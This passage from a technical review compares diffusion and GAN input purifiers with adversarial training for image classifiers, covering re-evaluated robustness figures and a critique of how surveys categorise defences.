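| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 90.1 | 46.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any error in 10 | 89.1 | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 | 91.0 | 39.5 |
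| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 93.3 | 42.8 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The *DiffBreak* tests used a larger classifier and stopped each attack once it succeeded, a practice Du's group criticises. They also used 256 images, so sampling error alone is about 6 points either way. Even so, apart from the any-error score, the three re-evaluations fall between 39 and 47 percent, well below the original claim but well above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network at this budget.

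Results on ImageNet fell too. The next table uses one architecture, WideResNet-50-2, and a budget of 4/255.

| Defence and evaluation | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2020), AutoAttack | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| DiffPure, Nie and colleagues | 71.2 | 44.4 |
| DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues, majority of 8 | 77.0 | 29.7 |
| DiffPure, Du and colleagues, average of 50 | 81.0 | 34.0 |

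Du's group used only 100 ImageNet images, and the undefended classifiers labelled 90 percent of them correctly, so the sample was easier than ImageNet as a whole. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22 percent on a smaller classifier, ResNet-50. Lee and Kim had found 38.7 percent for that architecture, almost the same as the 39.1 percent of an adversarially trained network, but they ran PGD for only 20 steps on ImageNet.

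### Tests that remain weak

A defence's measured accuracy on the same images can vary widely with the gradient the attack uses. Du's group tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack and measured 86.1 percent accuracy when the attack used BPDA with averaging, but 41.8 percent when it used exact gradients.

Researchers still use BPDA when exact gradients require too much computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it on an audio purifier because differentiating through the denoising process is computationally demanding. Audio may behave differently from images, but results obtained with BPDA warrant caution, as the early DiffPure figures turned out to.

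Even with exact gradients, an attack that stops early can overstate a purifier's robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on images of web-shop pages, like those an AI agent receives when it shops online. Its attack passes exact gradients through the denoiser. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages, with one restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. At a budget of 128/255, half of a pixel's range, two purifiers still had 30 and 35 percent accuracy on 10 pages. A budget that large should defeat any defence, so unless guessing explains those scores, the attack was still failing to find perturbations that work.

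### Beside adversarially trained classifiers

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for a perturbation budget of 8/255 has 98 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the list from about 2024, in which the top model has 71.1 percent robust accuracy and 93.3 percent clean accuracy. A later entry may rank higher.

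That model trained on 50 million synthetic images as well as the real ones, and it uses a larger network than most DiffPure tests. Lee and Kim provide a closer comparison because they use the same architecture for both defences. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 63.6 percent accuracy and an adversarially trained network kept 63.4 percent. Under PGD with averaging, DiffPure dropped to 46.8 percent and the trained network kept 66.0 percent. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against an ordinary classifier but weaker against a randomised purifier, so a table that uses it for both favours purification. Adversarial training leads by about 17 points when each defence is scored by its lower figure.

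With an L2 budget of 0.5, the two approaches differ much less. The next table summarises the comparison on CIFAR-10, with numbers in percent.

| | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89 to 93 | 93 for the leading model |
| Robust accuracy, L-infinity 8/255 | 39 to 47, one run or a vote | 71 for the leading model |
| Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | 78 to 79 | 79 to 82 |
| Work for each image | Many passes through a denoiser, then the classifier | One pass through the classifier |
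| Classifier retrained | No | Yes |

The L2 figures for DiffPure come from Lee and Kim and from Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues found 77.7 percent with 50 purifications but 70.0 percent with one. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows less change than an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which permits an L2 distance of up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. Purification may therefore work better against L2 attacks simply because the perturbations are smaller.

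DiffPure's 93 percent clean accuracy also requires purifying every image 50 times, so purification no longer has a clear advantage in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It still seems to have one on ImageNet, where the difference was about 3 points in the original tests and larger in the later ones, though part of the increase comes from voting and from the choice of images.

Studies disagree on whether combining the two defences helps. Nie's group reported that purification improved an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Kim found the reverse with their stronger attack. One such classifier kept 69.0 percent accuracy under attack by itself, 58.2 percent behind a diffusion purifier and 53.0 percent when the purifier added more noise. This may be because the classifier had learned to resist small changes to real images, whereas the purifier gives it new images that differ from the originals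 in larger ways. Zhou's group had seen the same decline with APE-GAN.

### Attacks that training did not cover

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for one kind of perturbation and can leave it vulnerable to others. Nie's group tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy was 49.0 percent under those attacks, 19.2 percent under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 4.8 percent under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. DiffPure, which was not trained on any of these attacks, reached 70.0, 70.9 and 55.0 percent respectively.

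These figures rely on the early attack methods, so DiffPure's true figures are probably lower. Its advantage may still be real, because adversarial training does not teach a network to resist types of change that the training never included. Kassis and colleagues found that when DiffPure used a majority vote, StAdv could defeat it only with noticeable distortion.

They then designed an attack that left DiffPure, with a majority vote, with 2.7 to 3.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. The attack applies a learned smoothing filter at each point, so neighbouring pixels change together rather than independently. Random noise hides these broad, gradual changes less well than fine-grained ones. The attack keeps the image within a set distance on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's responses, but has no L-infinity or L2 limit.

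Adversarial training did no better against the same attack, which reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 0.8 percent accuracy, although it is unclear from the description whether DiffPure was also in place. The attack works outside the usual perturbation budgets, so it doesn't contradict either defence's score within them. It does show that purification's wider coverage has limits and that a training-free defence can still be broken.

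*TARO* (2026) reports that its newer diffusion purifier remains substantially more robust to this attack than a DiffPure variant, whose robustness falls to zero. That test used 64 images and averaged the attack over 20 purifications, compared with 128 in the CIFAR-10 tests by Kassis's group. With so few images and a less thorough attack, the result justifies further testing but doesn't establish that the purifier has solved the problem.

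### Purifiers trained on attacks, and the GANs that remain

Some designs combine the two approaches by training the purifier on adversarial examples. Li's group did this with an autoencoder, and Wang's group did it with a GAN-based generator. *FlowPure* (2025) uses a continuous normalizing flow, a model that learns to transform one distribution of images smoothly into another, and contains no GAN.

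It comes in two versions. The first learns to map images perturbed by known attacks back to clean ones. It gives the best results against an attacker who ignores the purifier, with no loss of clean accuracy. The second trains on Gaussian noise and adds randomness at test time, and only this version outperforms earlier purifiers against fully adaptive attacks. Training on known attacks therefore seems to have the same weakness here as in APE-GAN. Recomputing the attacks against the current purifier would address this, but each attack step would have to run the diffusion model's whole denoising process.

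Work on GAN purifiers continues, mostly against other threats. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) cleans training data that an attacker may have poisoned, meaning altered so that a classifier trained on it misclassifies inputs the attacker chooses. It encodes each image using a limited set of learned patterns, then rebuilds the image from them. The tests used CIFAR-10 and three poisoning attacks, so they don't show whether the method works against an attacker who perturbs images at test time. Without the discriminator, the purifier still removed the poison, but the images were blurry and the classifier trained on them was less accurate.

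*RemedyGS* protects three-dimensional reconstruction software from photographs altered to use up excessive computing power. Here too, the discriminator is used to reduce blur. GANs have kept their speed advantage over diffusion models in these systems. *PUREVQ-GAN* needs one or a few passes per image and runs more than 50 times faster than purifiers that refine an image over hundreds of steps.

### One module for many classifiers

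Purification has practical advantages whether or not it outperforms adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A company with twenty image classifiers can put one purifier in front of all of them, including any whose weights it can't change. With adversarial training, it would have to retrain each classifier and train again whenever it replaced one. The company can also adjust the purifier's noise level, or switch the purifier off when clean accuracy matters more. Even older purification methods worked well against attackers who didn't know about the purifier.

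A single purifier can protect many classifiers, but only on images similar to those it was trained on. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on other datasets. With a model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, the classifier was 37.9 percent accurate under attack, compared with 35.5 percent for a comparable model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. With a model trained on pictures of food, accuracy was 7.7 percent. A company whose classifiers handle X-rays, road scenes and scanned documents would need either several purifiers or one trained on a very broad range of images.

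Purification can also use more computation at run time than it saves in training. Nie's group acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use. Lee and Kim's improved purifier cleans each CIFAR-10 image eight times in succession and repeats the procedure ten times for a vote, which takes 4,700 passes through the denoiser. In their own tests, its robust accuracy was 55.8 percent, still below that of adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. Because adversarial training adds computation once per classifier and purification adds it for every image, purification may take less computation overall for a few important images that pass through many classifiers. At these speeds, it is impractical for a camera that classifies thirty frames a second.

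## Whether a permanently attached generator is a separate kind of defence

Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey puts purifiers that protect an unchanged classifier in a separate category of defence, the network add-on. It puts the Generative Adversarial Trainer in the same category, although that method uses its generator only during training. The category therefore cannot be defined by having a generator in front of the classifier.

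### The three categories of 2018

Akhtar and Mian sort defences by what the defender changes:

- Modified training or input: the defender trains the classifier on different data, or alters images before the classifier receives them.
- Modified networks: the defender changes the classifier itself, for instance by adding layers or choosing another loss function.
- Network add-ons: the defender uses external models when classifying new images.

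They further divide modified networks and add-ons into complete defences, which try to label attacked images correctly, and detection-only methods, which flag them so that the system can reject them.

A modified network has a different architecture or different weights after training. An add-on "keeps the original model intact and appends external model(s) to it during testing". APE-GAN and the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN) both fit this definition of an add-on.

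The survey categorises other defences in ways that are harder to reconcile with this definition. Defences that alter an image before classification appear in all three categories, and so do defences that train on adversarial examples, although the two ideas are quite different.

| | Modified training or input | Modified network | Network add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the image first | JPEG compression, a separate data-transformation module | Gu and Rigazio's denoising autoencoder | APE-GAN, PRN, MagNet |
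| Training on adversarial examples | "Brute-force" adversarial training | Mądry's PGD training | Generative Adversarial Trainer |

The survey's placement of Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder is understandable, because the entry is mainly about their next step, a network trained with a smoothness penalty, which they tried after the stacked autoencoder had made the system more vulnerable. There is no similar explanation for separating "brute-force" training from Mądry's method. Both train a classifier on adversarial examples and change its weights, so both modify the network by the survey's definition.

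Akhtar and Mian's classification of MagNet is also odd. They list it as detection-only, which implies that it passes on every accepted image unaltered, yet they describe it as reforming images near the manifold of clean ones and passing them to the classifier. They count the PRN, which also combines a detector with a network that repairs images, as a complete defence. Some inconsistency is understandable, since most of the papers they reviewed were less than two years old.

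### The case for calling the trainer an add-on

Akhtar and Mian give one reason for their decision about the Generative Adversarial Trainer, which is that Lee and colleagues "propose to always train any network in this fashion". The reason needs a further premise before it supports the conclusion. Written out, the argument would be:

1. Lee and colleagues propose to train every network together with their generator.
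2. An external model that takes part in every training run is an add-on.
3. The generator is an external model.
4. Therefore the Generative Adversarial Trainer is an add-on.

Premise 1 overstates what Lee and colleagues wrote. They say their method can be applied to any neural network because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, which is a weaker claim than proposing that it always be used.

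Premise 2, which the survey leaves unstated, is the real problem, because it conflicts with the survey's own definition. The training algorithm in Lee's paper starts with a classifier and a generator and returns only the classifier's weights. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights that ordinary training would produce and $\theta_1$ for the weights after training against the generator. A purifying add-on and the trainer then give two different systems:

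$$\text{add-on: } f_{\theta_0}(g(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{trainer: } f_{\theta_1}(x)$$

The add-on inserts $g$ and leaves $\theta_0$ unchanged. The trainer fails both conditions because it changes the weights and inserts nothing. Lee's method would meet the first condition if "intact" referred only to architecture, but the survey contrasts add-ons with changes to "architecture/parameters". Under either reading, the method fails the second condition because the generator is absent at test time.

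Lee and colleagues compare their method to a baseball team's spring training, in which a trainer finds each player's weak points and works on them. The comparison is apt because the generator, like the trainer, is involved only in preparation. They also expect that the generator will eventually be unable to find an image that fools the classifier, and so would no longer be useful for training.

Premise 2 is also too broad. PGD is used in every run of PGD adversarial training, works with any differentiable classifier and lies outside the classifier's layers. If presence in every training run were enough, PGD adversarial training would also be an add-on, and the category would no longer separate purification from the defence researchers most often compare it with.

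That reason also excludes APE-GAN, which clearly belongs. APE-GAN is the only other defence in the survey's short section on GANs, and its generator plays no part in training the classifier. Shen and colleagues list it as an advantage that they can train APE-GAN without knowing the target's architecture or weights. APE-GAN must therefore be in the section for a different reason from the one that admits the trainer.

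The survey may have grouped the two methods simply because both borrow from GANs, as its section heading, "GAN-based defense", suggests.

### Does it matter that the generator learns?

A defender of the survey could answer that PGD is a fixed procedure, whereas the trainer's generator is a neural network with its own weights. The definition refers to external models, and PGD is not a model in the usual sense. Premise 2 would then be that a *learned* external network that takes part in every training run is an add-on, which no longer covers PGD.

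Lee's group wanted a perturbation function specific to the current classifier, whereas FGSM always applies the same formula. Their method also requires designing and tuning a second network and checking that it still produces strong attacks. These are good reasons to separate learned attackers from fixed ones within adversarial training, and Lee and colleagues themselves call their work "a novel adversarial training method".

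The reply still doesn't make the trainer an add-on, because the classifier's weights change and the generator is absent at test time. The revised premise would also cover methods such as defensive distillation, which Akhtar and Mian put under modified networks. Distillation, an early defence, trains a classifier in two rounds, using the class probabilities from the first as labels for the second. Much like Lee's generator, the first-round network is learned, helps with training and is then discarded.

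Another example is ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other, already trained networks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists it under re-training, alongside ordinary adversarial training.

Akhtar and Mian also use the term "external model" for operations that don't have to be learned. In their entry on feature squeezing, a detection method, one external model reduces the number of colour levels per pixel and the other smooths the image. If fixed operations like these can be external models, the survey itself does not draw the line between PGD and a learned generator.

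A company might keep the generator after training and run it again whenever it updates the classifier. The generator would then be a permanent part of maintenance, but the system that labels images, and that an attacker has to fool, would still contain only the classifier.

### Three meanings of permanent attachment

Some of the confusion comes from the idea of a fixed or permanent presence, which can mean at least three things.

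A generator can be present in every training run of the classifier, process every image at inference, or keep its weights frozen for as long as it is in use. These properties are independent, and none of them indicates whether the classifier has changed.

The table applies them to the main methods. AdvAE, from Li's group, is an adversarially trained autoencoder that leaves the classifier's weights fixed. The joint generator is the one Wang's group trained together with its classifier in 2021. The table includes AdvGAN as a hypothetical case in which a defender uses its perturbations as training data.

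| | In every training run | At every inference | Frozen while in use | Classifier unchanged | Meets the 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PRN | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MagNet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense-GAN, original classifier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense-GAN, classifier trained on reconstructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Half |
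| AdvAE | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint generator | Yes | Yes | Only at inference | No | Half |
| Generative Adversarial Trainer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AdvGAN used for training | Yes | No | Only if trained beforehand | No | No |
| PGD adversarial training | Yes | No | Has no weights | No | No |

"In every training run" refers to training the classifier, since every learned module needs its own training. The PRN and AdvAE are both trained with an already trained classifier attached, but that classifier doesn't change.

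Every method that fully meets the definition has a "No" in the first column. Presence in every training run, the property that Akhtar and Mian cite for the trainer, therefore doesn't show that a method belongs in the category. Frozen weights don't show it either. A defender could train an AdvGAN generator once, freeze it and train a classifier on its output, and the result would still be a modified classifier with nothing attached. That classifier would probably be weak, because it would have been trained against only one unchanging generator.

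The version of Defense-GAN whose classifier learns from reconstructions only half meets the definition. Its generator is permanent in all three senses, more so than any other in the table, but its classifier is no longer the original. Samangouei and colleagues say in their abstract that Defense-GAN doesn't modify the classifier's training procedure. This is true of the version with the original classifier, but it is true of the other version only if the choice of training data isn't part of the procedure. Even if the two versions are equally accurate, a company with a finished classifier would have to train it again to use the version that learns from reconstructions. At two thirds of a second per image, it would first take about nine hours on one graphics card to reconstruct the 50,000 images on which Samangouei's group trained.

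It is not always clear whether a generator is used "at every inference", because some are permanently installed but needed only occasionally. Each image passes through the PRN, but the classifier receives the PRN's output only if the detector has found a perturbation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe Jujutsu, which uses a GAN to repair images that contain an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed pattern that an attacker can stick on an object. Jujutsu first looks for the patch, and the GAN then fills in the affected region.

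A generator can also be attached near the end of a classifier instead of in front of it. *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coupled GANs to separate the output of a classifier's last fully connected layer into features related to the true class and features that mislead the classifier. The system labels the image from the class-related features, and a detector compares the two sets. This meets the 2018 definition as well as APE-GAN does, since the GANs work on the features of an existing classifier. However, the perturbation has already passed through most of the classifier before it reaches the GANs.

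### Three questions for a category

A category of defence is useful if knowing it saves someone from looking up the details. The most important details are what the owner must run on each image, what must be retrained when the classifier is replaced, and what an adaptive attacker must differentiate. The following groups differ in these details.

| | Runs on each image | Needs training with a new classifier | Attacker differentiates |
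|---|---|---|---|
| Independent purifier, such as APE-GAN | Purifier and classifier | Nothing else | Purifier and classifier together |
| Purifier fitted to one classifier, such as the PRN or AdvAE | Purifier and classifier | Probably the purifier | Purifier and classifier together |
| Purifier with a matched classifier, such as the joint generator | Purifier and classifier | Both, or the classifier on purified images | Purifier and classifier together |
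| Detector | Detector and classifier | The detector, if it uses the classifier's outputs | Both, with the added aim of avoiding detection |
| Training-loop generator | Classifier only | The classifier and a generator | Classifier only |

The 2018 definition, applied strictly, is a good guide to deployment, because an add-on means extra computation for every image. It is a less reliable guide to whether a defence needs retraining for a new classifier, because leaving the original model intact does not imply that the add-on can move to another. APE-GAN can move because its loss compares images. The PRN learned to restore one classifier's labels, and a different classifier may need a different correction. The loss of the denoiser HGD also depends on one classifier's outputs, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that HGD can protect others, so a purifier fitted to one classifier may still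 transfer.

With this definition, an attacker can at least tell whether a defence has an attached module to attack. Grouping the Generative Adversarial Trainer with APE-GAN hides the fact that the trainer has no such module, so someone evaluating it might look for one.

A defence's category in the table doesn't show how difficult the attack will be. "Purifier and classifier together" covers a single backward pass for APE-GAN, a 200-step search for Defense-GAN and a long chain of random denoising steps for DiffPure. These differences determined how long each defence's reported accuracy held up.

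### Other ways to sort the same methods

Samangouei and colleagues divide defences into those that change the training data, those that change the training procedure to reduce the size of gradients, and those that remove noise from the input. This grouping puts the Generative Adversarial Trainer with adversarial training and keeps all the purifiers together. The answers to all three practical questions are the same for the first two groups, so those groups don't need to be separate. The scheme has no separate group for pure detectors, and the version of Defense-GAN with a retrained classifier belongs in two groups.

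In *APE-GAN*, Shen and colleagues sort existing defences into only two classes, methods that make the classifier more robust and methods that detect adversarial images. They present removing the perturbation with a trained network as a new perspective, although Gu and Rigazio had already done this with an autoencoder in 2014. The grouping still makes clear whether an owner has to retrain the classifier or install a detector beside it.

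*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) divides defences into model-specific ones and model-agnostic ones, which try to remove perturbations from the input. It argues that attackers can adapt to model-specific defences, which therefore violate Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

That division helps with retraining, because a model-agnostic purifier should work with a new classifier. The appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle is much less convincing. Attackers have adapted to APE-GAN and Defense-GAN just as they adapted to defences built into classifiers. PGD-trained networks, by contrast, have held up fairly well against attackers who know everything about them. The paper reports that its best transformations stopped 60 percent of grey-box attacks and 90 percent of black-box ones, but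 neither figure covers an attacker with full knowledge, which is the case the principle addresses.

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a follow-up to the 2018 survey, restates the earlier categories in changed form as modifying the model to make it robust, modifying the input to remove perturbations, and adding external modules, "mainly detectors". It gives certified defences their own section because they all aim to provide guarantees, although most of them modify the model.

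The restated categories improve on the 2018 originals because they separate modified training from modified input, which the first category had combined. Modified training needs a retrained classifier but nothing extra at test time, while modified input needs an extra step at test time but no retraining. Adversarial training now fits under modified models, with or without a learned attacker. As described, APE-GAN would fit better under modified input, because it removes perturbations. The external modules would then be mostly detectors, and whether a GAN purifier is a separate kind of defence would become a question about input modification.

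*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) keeps network add-ons as a separate category, alongside adversarial training, network modifications and input transformations. It classes the PRN as an add-on and methods such as pixel deflection, which moves pixel values around, as transformations. An owner can use this distinction to see whether a defence has an extra network to train. Both kinds of defence leave the classifier unchanged, and the attacker has to deal with whatever alters the image in either case.

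Chen and colleagues adopt almost all of the 2018 scheme, including its placement of MagNet among the detectors. They generalise too far about add-on defences, writing that these need adversarial examples for training and that the GANs in both Defense-GAN and APE-GAN learn from a mixture of clean and adversarial images. In fact, Defense-GAN trains its generator only on clean images, and MagNet's autoencoder doesn't need adversarial images either. Chen and colleagues also write that GAN-based defences usually depend on the attack and cannot guarantee protection against unknown ones. That criticism is fair for APE-GAN, but dependence on a particular attack was never Defense-GAN's main weakness.

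The 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues has five groups for image classification: model modification, re-training, pre-processing, defences against patches, and others. Re-training answers all three practical questions, and so does pre-processing. The remaining groups are less helpful:

- Model modification includes ADNet, a detector that the survey itself describes as an independent module not tied to a specific model.
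- Patch defences share a type of attack. Jujutsu's GAN is there, whatever its resemblance to a purifier.
- The "others" include Defense-GAN, MagNet and HGD, together with a form of adversarial training against universal perturbations.

ComDefend, which compresses and then rebuilds each image with two neural networks, counts as pre-processing. It does the same job in the same position as MagNet's autoencoder, and the survey notes that both leave the classifier unmodified. The three questions don't explain why only one of them counts as pre-processing.

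Chattopadhyay and colleagues also match each defence to the attacks and datasets on which it worked, to help practitioners choose. The idea is good, but each entry is only as reliable as the original tests. The table lists FGSM and CW as the attacks covered by Defense-GAN but omits the adaptive attacks that later reduced its accuracy on MNIST to a few percent. It also lists the datasets as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but gives a best result for CIFAR-10. Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat the claim that HGD improves white-box robustness, although HGD did no better than an undefended network when Li's group attacked the whole system on MNIST.

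*Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021), a survey of a wider field, gives the clearest classification for GANs. It divides generative models by role into those that strengthen a classifier by showing where adversarial examples are likely to arise, and those that create a denoised version of the input. The Generative Adversarial Trainer belongs to the first group, and APE-GAN and Defense-GAN belong to the second. The role implies when the generator has to be present, which is during training for the first group and at inference for the second.

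Bauer and Bindschaedler note that denoising needs no change to the classifier, and that adversarial examples made by generative models may defeat it. Both remarks apply to purifiers but not to the trainer, which suggests that the division between them reflects a real difference. But the division doesn't cover methods without a generative model, so it can't replace a general taxonomy.

### Separate to install, joined under attack

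The practical reason to treat purification as a separate kind of defence is that an owner can add it to almost any classifier. Shen and colleagues argue that APE-GAN doesn't conflict with other defences because it only processes the input. They tested this by placing APE-GAN in front of adversarially trained classifiers and attacking with a two-step version of FGSM. With steps of 0.1, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 72.6 percent for the adversarially trained classifier alone and 26.5 percent with APE-GAN in front. On MNIST, the error rate fell from 32.0 to 1.9 percent.

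Those images came from attacks on the classifier without APE-GAN. Zhou's group found that adding the purifier can lower accuracy when the attacker targets both.

For that attacker, the system is one network with two sets of weights, $\phi$ in the purifier and $\theta$ in the classifier. In this view, an add-on is a defence that may change only $\phi$. APE-GAN and AdvAE both train $\phi$ and keep $\theta$ fixed. Adversarial training has no purifier and trains $\theta$, while the joint generator trains both sets. AdvAE is then adversarial training applied to the first layers of a deeper network, and it has more in common with Mądry's method than with APE-GAN, which learned from a fixed set of images.

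Defense-GAN, MagNet and diffusion purifiers fit this account less easily because their training involves no attacks. Any protection they give comes from a model of what clean images look like rather than from training against attacks. This difference may explain why DiffPure led in early tests under attacks that adversarial training had not covered.

If purification includes a separate kind of defence, it is distinguished by what the generator learned from. By that standard, Defense-GAN and MagNet belong with DiffPure, while APE-GAN, the PRN and AdvAE are closer to adversarial training. The 2018 definition of an add-on groups all six together.
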